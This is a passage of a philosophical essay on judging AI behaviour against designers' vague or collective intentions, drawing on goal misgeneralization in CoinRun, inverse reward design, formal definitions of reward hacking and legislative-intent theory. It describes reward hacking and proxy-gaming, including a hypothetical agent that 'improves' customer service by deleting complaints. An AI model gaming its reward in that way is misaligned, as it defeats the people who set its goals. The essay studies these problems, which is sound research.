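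According to the remaining account, semantic indeterminism, a word's boundary is as definite as a community's agreement about how to use it. Persians and Romans could draw the line for "heap" in different places without disagreeing about the sand itself. Polite smiles then count if the relevant community counts them, though it may be unclear which community that is when the programmers and the public use the word differently. People can handle borderline cases by agreeing on a rule, but this gives a lot of influence to whoever writes the rule. Dobbe and colleagues cite the European Commission's proposal for regulating AI, which would let providers develop some of the precise technical solutions for compliance at their own discretion.

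Dobbe and colleagues think each account gives only a partial answer, and that developers have to settle vague criteria by deliberating with the people a system affects. Their most useful distinction for judging intentions is between normative uncertainty, where the system has yet to learn a standard, and normative indeterminacy, where no prior standard or consensus exists. An evaluator who mistakes indeterminacy for uncertainty may keep looking for an intention the designers never had.

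The three accounts of vagueness agree on clear cases, such as that a single grain of sand is not a heap and a mountain of sand is. If muscles locked in place are clearly not what the programmers meant by smiling, an evaluator can say so without deciding which account is true.

### Judging a behaviour on every admissible reading

This suggests a way to repair the intention standard. An admissible reading is one way of making a vague goal precise that is compatible with everything the designers said and meant. An evaluator can collect the admissible readings and check the behaviour against each of them:

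- If it fails on every admissible reading, it is definitely unintended.
- If it passes on every admissible reading, it is definitely acceptable.
- If it passes on some and fails on others, the intention leaves the matter undetermined.

Philosophers use the same method for vague words and call it supervaluation. It is attractive because nobody has to choose the one correct reading. The paperclip company's executives may never decide whether staples count, but a world with no people left to use the paperclips counts as a failure on every reading they could accept.

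The video game CoinRun provides a good test. A character starts at the left of a level and must get past obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. The agents received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. The researchers then moved the coin to random places. The trained agents generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end of the level.

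The goal descriptions "get the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" fit the training levels equally well. If both readings are allowed, the verdicts are as follows.

| Behaviour | "Get the coin" | "Reach the right-hand end" | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent gets a coin at the right-hand end | Passes | Passes | Definitely acceptable |
| The agent falls into a pit on the way | Fails | Fails | Definitely unintended |
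| The agent runs past a moved coin to the end | Fails | Passes | Undetermined |
| The agent gets a moved coin, which ends the level | Passes | Fails | Undetermined |

The fall into the pit is definitely unintended, because no one could have wanted it on either reading. It is also a failure of skill, and Langosco and colleagues count deaths like this separately from cases where an agent competently pursues the wrong goal. So we can be sure that something went wrong without knowing what kind of failure it was.

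The bottom row of the table lists the agent's success as undetermined, even though finding the coin in its new position is exactly what the game is about. The mistake was to treat every description that fits the training levels as admissible. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which introduced CoinRun, describes the goal of each level as collecting its single coin, which is the only source of reward. "Reach the right-hand end" fits what the agent experienced in training but conflicts with the goal the designers stated, so it was never an admissible reading, and the agent that ran past the coin definitely failed.

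A designer with a clear goal can therefore still give a system training that is compatible with several goals. This is very common in machine learning. Maier, Maier and David point out in *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) that vastly more predictors fit a finite set of training data than are optimal in the world at large. For example, an image classifier may learn to associate insects with the foliage behind them and then fail to recognise an insect against another background. This failure would not show that its developers were unclear about what counts as an insect.

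Designers can sometimes narrow the range of outcomes that training allows with small changes to the training levels. Langosco and colleagues found that agents learned to pursue moved coins much more reliably when as few as 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins spread evenly over the rightmost 20% of the level could handle coins anywhere. These changes gave the agents evidence that the researchers already had, without changing what the researchers intended.

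Another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments is a better example of a goal that the designers' intentions also leave open. They trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then put it in mazes that contained a red diagonal line and a yellow gem. Leaving aside trips where it had to cross the line to reach the gem, it went for the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials. The agent had been rewarded for finding a yellow line, and neither object was one. Langosco and colleagues say this is goal misgeneralization "if it is meant to collect lines and not gems". Unless the researchers had settled on either "find the line" or "find the yellow thing", both are admissible, so the right answer here is "undetermined".

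### Who decides which readings are admissible

The repair works only if evaluators can tell which readings belong in the set, and "admissible" is defined in terms of what the designers meant. If evaluators already knew what the designers meant, they would have little need for the repair. They usually have only partial evidence, such as documents, rewards, tests and the evident purpose of the project, and reasonable people can weigh it differently. The boundary of the set may also be vague. For example, "a smile is any face with the corners of the mouth turned up" might pass as a dictionary definition, but it is a very poor account of what Bostrom's programmers wanted.

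Small disagreements about which readings of a goal are admissible can have large effects. A behaviour is definitely unintended only if it fails on every admissible reading, so adding one lenient reading is enough to turn a definite failure into an undetermined case. A company can therefore keep its system's behaviour from being classed as a failure by defending just one reading on which the behaviour passes. A critic can likewise make a definite success undetermined by defending one strict reading on which the behaviour fails. Evaluators who admit too many readings will reach hardly any definite verdicts.

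Petersen's paper offers a partial answer based on specificationism, a view in ethics on which people reason by filling in goals that are too abstract to act on, and test each way of filling them in by how well it coheres with their other aims and beliefs. A paperclip executive who had never thought about 20-nanometre paperclips could rule them out by reasoning that the company makes paperclips to hold paper together. This gives evaluators a reason to drop readings that make no sense given the designers' other commitments, including the one that equates smiling with the position of the mouth. Sometimes more than one reading will remain. Petersen admits that the exact nature of coherence reasoning is "up for grabs", and both readings of the maze task cohere with wanting to study how agents generalise.

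The undetermined zone also grows as tasks become more open-ended. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) show that even the goal of a mouse looking for cheese in a maze can be specified in many ways. The mouse might want this piece of cheese or any piece, it might want to eat the cheese now or claim it and eat it later, and it might or might not be satisfied with part of it. Any goal described by *n* conditions can be specified more finely with *n* + 1. Rajcic and Søgaard are discussing how to attribute goals to AI systems, and they conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, but the same questions arise about what a designer wanted.

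Many of them make no difference to the verdict. If there is one piece of cheese in the maze and the mouse eats all of it immediately, it succeeds on every one of these readings. A question matters only when different answers would lead to different verdicts on what the system did. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a behaviour breaks no requirement the designers had settled, and that each question they left open has an independent one-in-ten chance of mattering in this way. With three open questions, the chance that the behaviour passes on every reading is

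$$0.9^3 \approx 0.73.$$

With twenty open questions, as there might easily be if someone asks an agent to improve a company's customer service, it falls to

$$0.9^{20} \approx 0.12.$$

Behaviours that looked acceptable lose their definite verdict in this calculation. Definite failures are much less affected, because every admissible reading includes whatever the designers had settled. An agent that improves customer service by deleting the complaints fails however the twenty open questions are answered. In open-ended tasks, then, the repaired standard should still be fairly good at identifying some behaviour as unintended, but it will seldom show that behaviour was exactly what the designers wanted.

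### Treating the goal as an unknown quantity

Counting readings gives an eccentric reading as much weight as an obvious one. Another way to repair the standard is to assign a probability to each reading. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) presents a method for doing this. In its example, an engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She writes a reward function that works well for grass and dirt, the terrain she expects. Later the robot encounters lava, which Alice never considered. Her reward function gives lava no sensible value, so a robot that takes the function literally may drive into it.

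Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose that the robot should treat the reward function Alice wrote as evidence about what she wants, not as the definition of it. They assume that designers tend to choose rewards that produce good behaviour in the environment they have in mind. Let $\tilde{w}$ be the weights Alice wrote, $w^*$ the weights that represent what she truly wants, and $\tilde{M}$ the training environment. A path $\xi$ through the environment has features $\phi(\xi)$, such as how much grass it crosses, and its true value is $w^{*\top}\phi(\xi)$, the features multiplied by their true weights and added up. The likelihood that Alice writes $\tilde{w}$ is then

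$$P(\tilde{w} \mid w^*, \tilde{M}) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}\left[w^{*\top}\phi(\xi) \mid \xi \sim \pi(\xi \mid \tilde{w}, \tilde{M})\right]\right).$$

The expectation is the average value, by Alice's real standards, of the paths a robot would take in training if it followed the reward $\tilde{w}$. The higher this average, the more likely she is to have written that reward. The number $\beta$ represents how good she is at designing rewards.

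The robot then uses Bayes' rule to reason backwards from the reward to the goal. If $\tilde{\phi}$ stands for the average features of the training paths, the posterior probability that the true weights are $w$ is

$$P(w = w^* \mid \tilde{w}, \tilde{M}) \propto \frac{\exp(\beta\, w^\top \tilde{\phi})}{\tilde{Z}(w)}\, P(w).$$

Here $P(w)$ is the prior, the probability the robot gave to $w$ before it saw Alice's reward, and $\tilde{Z}(w)$ is the sum of the same exponential over all the rewards she could have written.

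Suppose the robot considers just two possibilities, that lava is harmless and that it is harmful. A short route across the lava is worth 10 if lava is harmless and −90 if it is harmful. A long route around it is worth 8 either way. At even odds, the expected values are

$$\text{short: } \tfrac{1}{2}(10) + \tfrac{1}{2}(-90) = -40, \qquad \text{long: } \tfrac{1}{2}(8) + \tfrac{1}{2}(8) = 8.$$

The robot should go around, even though Alice's reward included no penalty for lava.

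Alice's reward leaves the odds exactly where they started, because the training environment had no lava in it. Whatever reward she wrote, the robot's path would have crossed no lava, so the lava entry in $\tilde{\phi}$ is always zero. The two sets of weights differ only in the weight they put on lava, and multiplying that weight by zero removes the difference. They therefore give the same value to $w^\top\tilde{\phi}$ for every reward she could have written, and so the same value to $\tilde{Z}(w)$. Only the priors are left:

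$$\frac{P(\text{harmful} \mid \tilde{w}, \tilde{M})}{P(\text{harmless} \mid \tilde{w}, \tilde{M})} = \frac{P(\text{harmful})}{P(\text{harmless})}.$$

The source of the prior therefore matters a lot. If *p* is the probability that lava is harmful, the short route has an expected value of 10 − 100*p*, which is higher than 8 whenever *p* is below 2%. A robot that starts out 99% sure that unfamiliar terrain is harmless would drive into the lava, and Alice's reward would give it no reason to reconsider. Choosing a prior is hard in much the same way as choosing the admissible readings, although small changes to a prior usually do less damage than adding or removing a reading.

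Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a more cautious rule in their own experiments. Their robot sampled possible reward functions from the posterior and planned for the worst of them. In the example above, the worst result is −90 on the short route and 8 on the long one, so the robot goes around unless its sample omits the possibility of harm. This is close to looking for behaviour that is tolerable on every admissible reading. In a simulated grid with no lava in training and 5% lava in the tests, their robot entered the lava less often than one that took the reward literally. This held even when the robot had no sensor that identified lava, although the task became much harder when Alice's reward depended on a classifier that could mistake lava for the target. The drawback is that the robot avoids good surprises too. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say it would avoid an unexpected giant pot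 of gold, and they expect a robot will need to ask its designer questions.

### The assumption of a true reward

Inverse reward design tries to infer what the designer wants, which assumes that she wants something definite. The problem's definition includes a true reward, and in the experiments the researchers decided that the true objective of Alice, the designer, included avoiding lava. A follow-up paper, *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), states the assumption explicitly, referring to a true reward function "which the designer knows implicitly". Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also warn that the method will not work well unless the prior gives some weight to a reasonable approximation of the true reward.

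This amounts to treating all vagueness as ignorance, as an epistemicist would. Assigning even odds to lava makes sense if Alice has an attitude to lava that the robot does not know. If her intention does not extend to lava at all, there is no fact about it for the probabilities to describe. The robot's choice may still be sensible, because the long route is good either way. But a sensible hedge is not enough for an evaluator to conclude that driving through the lava *went against what Alice intended*.

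The formal definition of reward hacking rests on a similar assumption. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) motivate the definition by distinguishing a proxy from a true reward, but it applies to any two reward functions. The pair is hackable if some change of policy raises the score on one and lowers it on the other, so swapping the two functions makes no difference. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that this symmetry is counter-intuitive, and their example of a cleaning robot shows why. A house has an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values all three equally, so the true reward is [1, 1, 1], but the robot's reward is [1, 0, 0], for the attic alone. Cleaning only the attic earns 1 on both rewards, while cleaning the bedroom and kitchen earns 0 on the robot's and 2 on the owner's. The pair is hackable because switching from the bedroom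 and kitchen to the attic raises the robot's reward and lowers the owner's, and a robot that cleans only the attic has failed the owner.

Now suppose the owner cares only about the attic and someone mistakenly built the robot to value every room. The same two reward functions are still hackable with respect to each other, but the robot that cleans the bedroom and kitchen is now the one that has gone wrong. The mathematics shows that the two objectives conflict, but someone still has to specify which one, if either, the owner holds.

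Because the definition works for any two reward functions, we can also apply it to two readings of a vague goal. Skalse and colleagues prove that if we consider all possible policies, including those that choose actions at random, two reward functions are hackable unless they rank all policies identically or one of them is indifferent between all policies. So if two readings of a goal rank policies at all differently, and neither is completely indifferent, they will rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. The theorem applies to simplified environments with finitely many states and actions, and the opposing policies may be ones that no training process would find. The two readings may also disagree about which policy is better but agree about whether each is good enough. Even so, designers should not expect slight vagueness in a reward to be harmless everywhere.

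*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking in a way that is closer to ordinary judgements of failure. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under some base policy, such as typical human driving, and reward hacking occurs if optimising the proxy leads to a lower true reward than the base policy achieves. In a traffic simulation where the true reward is a shorter total commute, a system has hacked its reward if it leaves everyone stuck for longer than human drivers would. This threshold helps with vagueness, because people who disagree about exactly how to value a commute may still agree that the result is worse than ordinary driving. But the comparison still uses the true reward, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls the "ground-truth reward function" when it adopts this definition.

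Researchers can reasonably assume a true reward in order to study what happens when a system optimises something else. They can measure how far the system's behaviour departs from that reward without explaining where the reward came from. But the measurement is not evidence that anyone intended that reward.

### What behaviour can reveal about a goal

Watching what designers do will often leave several candidates for the true reward, as Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) show in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. Many reward functions can fit the same expert demonstrations or comparisons between trajectories equally well, even with infinite data.

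Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every reward, for instance, doesn't change which behaviour is best. Other ambiguity disappears with more varied observations. The CoinRun agents' behaviour fitted both "move right" and "move to the wall at the end" until Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept going right. Success rates alone can be misleading. In a later study, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels. This is weak evidence that it was pursuing the coin, because the baseline rate was 55.50% and the small difference could easily have come from the agent's skill at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends.

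*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that however much we observe a person's behaviour, observation alone cannot determine what they want. People make mistakes, so what they do depends both on what they want and on how well they pursue it. Armstrong and Mindermann represent a person as a reward function *R* and a planner *p* that turns the reward into a policy, so that *p*(*R*) = π. They prove that any policy is compatible with any reward function, because one can always choose a planner that produces the observed policy whatever the reward is.

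Preferring the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour doesn't show what they want. If the behaviour fits a reward *R* and a planner *p*, it fits equally well the opposite reward, −*R*, and a planner that reverses the reward it is given and then acts as *p* would. The second pair is hardly any more complicated. The Lego researchers' behaviour could therefore be that of people who wanted stacked bricks and worked competently towards that end, or equally that of people who wanted bricks flipped upside down and consistently did the opposite of what would achieve this. Asking the researchers would not settle it without further assumptions, because their answers are also behaviour, and the reversed planner would have them say the opposite of what they want.

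Armstrong and Mindermann think people get past this problem by relying on normative assumptions, which are beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People often agree about one another's preferences and mistakes, which suggests that they share many of these assumptions. As evidence that this agreement has limits, Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which American and Indian participants explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and experiments in which people changed their minds about which choice was rational. But they say that their result is "no reason for despair", since a few modest assumptions might let observers work out the rest.

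The theorem also leaves open whether designers have definite intentions. A person may have one of two goals even if their behaviour alone cannot show which. Evaluators can conclude that the Lego researchers wanted the bricks stacked by assuming only that the researchers were reasonably competent and sincere. The same assumptions do not settle whether the maze agent should have gone for the red line or the yellow gem, and more observation would not settle it either unless its designers had already decided.

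## Whose intentions count when a system has many makers

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine an engineer, Alice, who writes the reward for her own robot, so it is clear whose goal the robot should serve. But many people usually contribute to the goal of a commercial AI system, and their intentions may conflict even when each person's intention is definite. An evaluator then has to decide whose intentions count, or how to combine them, before using them to judge the system's behaviour.

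Suppose an AI company develops a language model, and an airline uses it in a chatbot that deals with passengers after the airline cancels a flight. At least seven groups of people help to shape what the chatbot aims at:

- The AI company's executives decide what kind of product to build and how much delay or expense they will accept to make it safer.
- The authors of its behaviour guidelines write down how the model should act, for example that it should not mislead people.
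- Its engineers turn these aims into a training process, choosing the data, the rewards and the weight each reward gets.
- Paid raters compare pairs of answers, and the company uses their choices to train a program that scores later answers.
- Environment builders make practice tasks for the model and the automatic checks that determine whether it has completed them.
- The airline writes the chatbot's standing instructions and connects it to the booking system.
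- Passengers make the immediate requests.

Some of these people have no intentions about the chatbot. A rater may have no opinion about how an airline should treat its passengers, and may never learn that an airline uses the model. The raters' choices still matter because they are part of the specification.

Members of one group can also disagree among themselves. When OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, its raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time, according to the 2022 paper that introduced the model. That figure is now history, but it shows how little an agreement rate reveals about intentions. If all the raters had the same view of what makes a good answer, and each picked the wrong one by mistake 16% of the time, two of them would agree on

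$$0.84^2 + 0.16^2 \approx 0.73$$

of the comparisons. The rate would be the same if nobody made mistakes but a fixed 16% of the raters always held the opposite view. Giving raters the same comparisons twice would help to tell these cases apart, since careless raters would often change their answers and dissenters would not.

### A goal that took shape during the work

People who work together may not have settled on a goal when they start. Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, describe six months of fieldwork with a data-science team at a large American e-commerce company. One of them worked there as a data scientist and conducted more than 50 interviews. The project they describe was for a subsidiary they call CarCorp, which sells car dealers the details of people who want to buy a car on credit but have low credit scores or little credit history. Its project manager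 wanted to improve the quality of these "leads" so that dealers would keep buying them. The meaning of "quality" changed as follows:

1. Some of the staff thought quality depended on a person's salary, and others on whether the dealer had the car the person wanted. They agreed that a good lead brought the dealer business.
2. They took this to mean a person the dealer could finance. Dealers had different approval rules, so the task became matching each person with the dealer most likely to say yes.
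3. Few dealers told CarCorp whom they had approved, and the data scientists said that matching was impossible without this information.
4. CarCorp had a rough credit score for about a tenth of its leads. The business team hoped that a model could predict scores for the rest, and that a high score could stand in for a dealer's approval.
5. The scores came as ranges that overlapped, which made them awkward to use. The business analysts knew from market research and trade wisdom that a score above 500 greatly improved a person's chances. The task became predicting whether someone's score was above 500.

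The models did little better than chance on people close to the threshold, and the company eventually halted the project. But even if the final version had worked perfectly, it would have discarded a borrower with a score of 480 even when a particular dealer had often financed people like her. The matching version would have sent her to that dealer. Discarding her would have met the last target the team adopted but gone against the project manager's original aim.

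Passi and Barocas conclude that lead quality was a product of how the team defined and measured it, rather than something already there to measure. This is true of the detailed target but goes too far as a description of the whole goal, which they say stayed recognisably similar throughout. Everyone wanted leads that brought dealers business, and a system that invented customers would have gone against that intention at any point in the project.

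The study followed one company in 2017 and concerned a predictive model, not an agent, though Passi and Barocas saw similar dynamics in the company's other projects. *Measurement as Bricolage* (2025) still calls it the most detailed account of how data scientists formulate problems in practice. The study is good evidence that a team can form its goal while doing the work, but it cannot show how often this happens at AI companies today.

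When a goal changes, the evaluator has to say which version counts. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, argues that evaluators should judge systems against targets fixed before anyone knows the outcome, because otherwise people can describe almost any harm as unintended. Harm is easier to describe this way when a system has many makers, because after a bad outcome one of them can usually say truthfully that it was not what she wanted.

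### The argument from legislatures

Lawyers have argued about a similar problem for nearly a century. Courts often interpret a statute by asking what the legislature intended, but a legislature may have hundreds of members. In 1930 the legal scholar Max Radin wrote that the chance of them all having exactly the same situations in mind was "infinitesimally small". *Congress Is a "They," Not an "It"*, a 1992 paper by the political scientist Kenneth Shepsle, also objects to treating a legislature as if it had a single intention.

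Doerfler (2017), in *Who Cares How Congress Really Works?*, sets out two versions of the argument. In one of them, legislators vote for the same bill for incompatible reasons. One may support a health policy because she thinks it will work, and another because he thinks it will fail but will make a good fig leaf. The other version concerns preferences that go round in a circle. Imagine that three colleagues are deciding what an agent should do when it gets stuck. Their rankings, best first, are:

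- Ana: stop, retry, skip the step.
- Ben: retry, skip the step, stop.
- Cleo: skip the step, stop, retry.

Two of the three prefer stopping to retrying, two prefer retrying to skipping, and two prefer skipping to stopping. Whichever option they choose, a majority would prefer another. If they vote on two options at a time, the result depends on the order of the votes, so it may reflect who set that order more than what the group wanted.

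Legal theorists who disagree about much else often share this kind of scepticism. Manning (2015), in *Inside Congress's Mind*, finds it in schools ranging from legal realism to modern textualism. As he describes them, these schools agree that Congress has no intention about the difficult issues that typically end up in court. This is weaker than the claim that Congress has no intentions at all.

In 1966, the philosopher Mac Callum found a similar gap in the sceptics' reasoning in *Legislative Intent*. One sceptic had argued that legislators who vote for a law about furniture could not share an intention about linoleum, because they might not agree even after careful reflection. Mac Callum replied that they might still agree, and that even if they disagreed about linoleum, they could agree about chairs. The makers of the airline's chatbot may likewise disagree about how hard it should push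 vouchers, but presumably none of them wants it to steal passengers' card details.

Mac Callum also separates what a legislator wants a law to achieve from what he wants it to do for his career. This distinction removes some of the apparent conflict among a system's makers. An executive who hopes a product will raise the share price and an engineer who hopes it will earn her a promotion have different motives, but they may intend the system to behave in the same way.

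### Three people and a code library

Even when the makers' intentions concern the same behaviour, following the majority can lead to a contradiction. Suppose a team of three, A, B and C, gives a coding agent a task, and the agent copies a function from a public code library. This violates the team's intention if the agent had to do the task without outside help and a public library counts as outside help. A accepts both premises, B accepts only the first, and C accepts only the second. Each premise has majority support, and together they imply a violation, but two of the three members would say there was none.

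| | The agent had to work without outside help | A public library is outside help | Copying the function violated the team's intention |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each person's views are consistent, but the majority's are not, because most of the team accept each premise and most reject the conclusion that follows from them. Two evaluators could therefore reach opposite verdicts and both say that they had followed the majority. One who asks the team about the rules and then applies them will report a violation, while one who asks whether the agent did anything the team didn't want will report that it did not.

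This problem also affects rules other than majority voting. Suppose a rule for combining people's judgements must work whatever consistent views they hold, give everyone equal weight, and settle each proposition in the same way, based only on people's views on that proposition. In 2002, the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit proved that no such rule always produces a complete and consistent set of judgements for the group when the propositions are connected as they are in the table.

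It doesn't take an unusual team to produce this result. In a large team where a share *p* of the members accepts each premise, and accepting one premise is independent of accepting the other, a share *p*² accepts both. There is a majority for each premise and a majority against the conclusion whenever

$$p > \tfrac{1}{2} \quad \text{and} \quad p^2 < \tfrac{1}{2}, \quad \text{that is, when } 0.5 < p < 0.71.$$

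The problem gets worse with more conditions. If an agent's work has to meet ten conditions, and 90% of the team think it met any given one, then only 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, think it met all ten, again assuming their opinions are independent. Real opinions seldom are, so these numbers are only a guide, but they suggest that a large majority of the team can think the work failed overall even when a large majority agrees that it met each condition.

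Similar problems affect systems that learn from many people's preferences. Großmann cites Ge and colleagues (2024), who show that standard ways of combining these preferences into a reward can violate basic consistency requirements.

A majority account is also hard to apply when people have no opinion. Collins and Tan, in *Legislative Intent and Agency*, point out that many legislators have never thought about what a bill means, so they have no view to count. They add that a group need not hold an opinion that all its members share. Every member of a university might support the same political party without the university supporting it. Likewise, an AI company's engineers could all dislike vouchers without the company disliking them.

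The table therefore refutes the idea that a team intends whatever most of its members think on each question, but the team may still have an intention of some other kind.

### Plans that people adopt together

People who do something together usually share more than matching private aims. Two strangers who walk side by side through a park each intend to walk through it, but they aren't taking a walk together. Doerfler uses this example, from the philosopher Margaret Gilbert, to explain what a shared intention requires. On accounts like Bratman's, each person has to intend that *we* take the walk, know that the other intends this too, and intend to coordinate, for instance by keeping the same pace. Adding up people's private intentions can't show that any of these conditions is met.

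Richard Ekins applied the idea to legislatures in his 2012 book *The Nature of Legislative Intent*. He describes group action as the pursuit of a common purpose through a "jointly accepted plan of action", in a passage quoted in New Rambler Review's *The Best of All Possible Congresses*. According to Brand's review of *The Nature of Legislative Intent*, Ekins thinks all legislators share a standing intention that a bill should become law if it gets enough votes. Legislators who vote against a bill share it too, so the legislature can intend something that many of its members oppose.

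This helps with part of the coding example. If the three colleagues had agreed that whatever they wrote in the task description would be the plan, and the description ruled out outside help, the agent had to work without it, even though C would have preferred otherwise. But the plan may not settle whether a public library counts as outside help. In such cases Ekins asks what a reasonable sole legislator who attended to the context would probably have meant. That test may not settle the question either, because A and B both seem reasonable and they disagree.

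Collins and Tan object that this imaginary legislator has little to do with the real legislature. On their account, the intention behind a statute depends on how the statute relates to the legislature's other commitments, whatever its members were thinking when they passed it. If the coding team had previously rejected an agent's work for using the same library, that decision would be a good reason to count the library as outside help now, despite B's opinion. The account gives no answer for a new team with no such history.

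Brand argues against Ekins that the more an interpreter idealises a legislature's intention, the less that intention affects the interpretation, until it becomes a "mere pass-through" for whatever an ideal legislator would have wanted. The objection has less force against an evaluator who relies on the team's past decisions, because those are facts about the team. It is quite damaging to an evaluator who asks only what a sensible team would have meant, since that evaluator could reach the same verdict without learning anything about the people involved.

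Soames (2023), in *Plural Agents, Private Intentions, and Legal Interpretation*, shows how a shared procedure can settle a question on which people's private intentions differ. Two employers, Smith and Jones, sign a memo telling their employee Mary to ship textiles to Athens only on the *Peerless*. Two ships of that name are bound for Athens, and each man means a different one. But company procedure allows Mary to use only ships in the current register, which lists the ship Jones means and not the one Smith means. Soames concludes that they jointly instructed her to use the registered ship, because both intended her to follow the memo as the company's procedures would interpret it. He applies the same reasoning to legislatures, and accepts that a law may then have a meaning that two-thirds of the legislators would have voted against.

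This is a convincing account of what the two men told Mary to do, but a less convincing one of what they intended to happen. When the textiles leave on Jones's ship, Mary has done her job, but Smith has not got what he intended. The intention standard is meant to identify this kind of gap. If we define a team's intention as what an informed reader would take from its documents and procedures, the standard can still identify the flipped Lego brick as a failure, because the researchers' own documents made their aim clear. But it could not identify a failure that arose because everyone on the team had made the same mistake in writing the instructions.

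Some of a system's makers may not be part of any joint plan. The philosopher Scott Shapiro imagines a homeowner who pays one contractor to scrape the old paint off a house and another to apply a new coat. The first contractor doesn't care whether anyone repaints the house. Shapiro thinks the two contractors still intentionally painted the house together. Doerfler disagrees, saying the painted house is only a foreseeable result of what each did. A rater who compares answers for an hourly wage is in much the same position as the first contractor. If Doerfler is right, disagreements among raters don't show that the makers' plan is divided, unless the company has left part of the plan to the raters, such as deciding what makes an answer helpful.

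### Letting someone decide

Leaving part of a plan to someone else is normal in a company. Doerfler's example is a corporation whose chief lawyer intends to settle a lawsuit. We can say that the corporation intends to settle, even if most of its employees have never heard of the case, because its members share an intention to let the chief lawyer control legal strategy. This also means that a group can intend something even if some of its members have no opinion about it.

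Doerfler argues that Congress lacks intentions mainly because it has no arrangement of this kind. Its members do not, for example, share an intention to treat a bill's sponsors as authorities on what it means. But AI companies are corporations, and their employees generally accept that some people have the authority to set goals for others. The comparison with Congress therefore supports scepticism about AI developers less than it first seems to. If B leads the coding team and is responsible for deciding what counts as outside help, the library was allowed and the agent did nothing wrong. A and C can accept this without changing their minds about libraries.

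It is hard to show that someone had the authority to decide the particular question. Mac Callum considers a legislature that delegates the details of a law to drafters and committees, and says we would have to justify each delegation separately. In the CarCorp project, for example, the threshold of 500 came from business analysts who were trying to make a data scientist's work easier. If the company gave them authority to define a good lead, discarding the borrower with a score of 480 was what the company intended. If it only asked them to find a convenient way of measuring good leads, discarding her went against the company's intention, because the measure failed to do the job they had chosen it for. Passi and Barocas describe a long negotiation between the teams, and it is hard to find a point at which anyone received the authority to settle what "quality" meant.

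Mac Callum also raises the more basic problem that a legislature must intend to delegate before it can delegate anything, and we need some account of what that intention is. In a company, it is presumably an intention the members share about who decides. Authority therefore can't replace the idea of a jointly adopted plan, but it lets people adopt a plan with very little in it, perhaps only the name of the person in charge.

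That person must also have formed an intention before the behaviour occurs. An executive with the final say over an agent's goals may be telling the truth when she announces after an accident that she never wanted it to use outside servers. But her right to set the goal doesn't make her an authority on what the goal was before the accident.

### Counting only what everyone rejects

An evaluator could avoid choosing among the makers by calling a behaviour unintended only if all the relevant people reject it. This resembles checking a behaviour against every admissible reading of a vague goal, with people in place of readings. It fits Soames's example well, because Smith and Jones disagree about the ship but both want the textiles to go to Athens. Sending them to Rome would go against what both intended.

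The rule also avoids the contradiction in the table, because if everyone accepts both premises, everyone who is consistent accepts the conclusion. List and Pettit's theorem does not apply to it because it does not give a complete set of judgements. In the coding example, the three colleagues are not unanimous about any of the propositions, so the rule leaves every proposition undecided.

As the number of people grows, the rule finds fewer failures. Suppose each of the chatbot's seven groups of makers has one representative, and each representative has an independent 90% chance of rejecting some piece of bad behaviour. The chance that all seven reject it is

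$$0.9^7 \approx 0.48.$$

People's views of really bad behaviour are more closely connected than this, so the true figure should be higher. But one dissenter is enough to prevent the verdict. If "reject" means having an actual attitude, one person who has never considered the matter is also enough. The raters, for example, have no views about airline vouchers, so on that reading, if they are among the relevant people, nothing the chatbot does with vouchers can be unintended.

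The evaluator could leave out people who have no opinion, but would also have to leave out some who do. A criminal who persuades a chatbot to help with a fraud is a user who approves of the result. Unless the evaluator excludes him, the behaviour does not count as unintended, even if everyone else objects. One good reason to exclude him is that nobody with authority over the system agreed to let him use it for fraud. The rule therefore still needs an account of authority to determine whose rejection matters.

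### Designers, deployers and users

Authority within a company does not extend to its customers, who may use a system for their own purposes. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a proposal for a 2026 philosophy conference, gives customers a role in determining what an AI system is for. It introduces the deployment function, which a system has if people "design, deploy, or use it to" do something. A chatbot that a company deploys to answer factual questions has that function, even if it was trained to predict the next word of a text.

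The proposal is mainly meant to explain what the internal states of AI systems represent. Other philosophers base this on a system's history, in particular on what training selected for. According to the proposal, current purposes suit researchers' aims better, because researchers usually examine a model's internal workings to find out how it performs, or fails to perform, the tasks that people now use it for. A part of the system gets its function from what it contributes to the function of the whole, even if the engineers know nothing about it. A comparable case is Roman concrete, which was durable in seawater because of mineral structures that the Romans could not have conceived of. Nobody intended those structures, but on this account they had a function because they helped the concrete do what its makers wanted.

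The proposal also provides a standard of failure, since a system is supposed to do what its function requires. But under its definition, a system gets a function if someone designs, deploys or uses it for that purpose. A system can therefore have conflicting functions, and the proposal offers no way of ranking them. If someone uses a chatbot to write fraudulent emails, writing them becomes one of its functions, and it fails at that function when it refuses. This may be harmless in a theory of what a model's internal states represent, but an evaluator who has to say whether the refusal was a failure needs to know which function takes priority.

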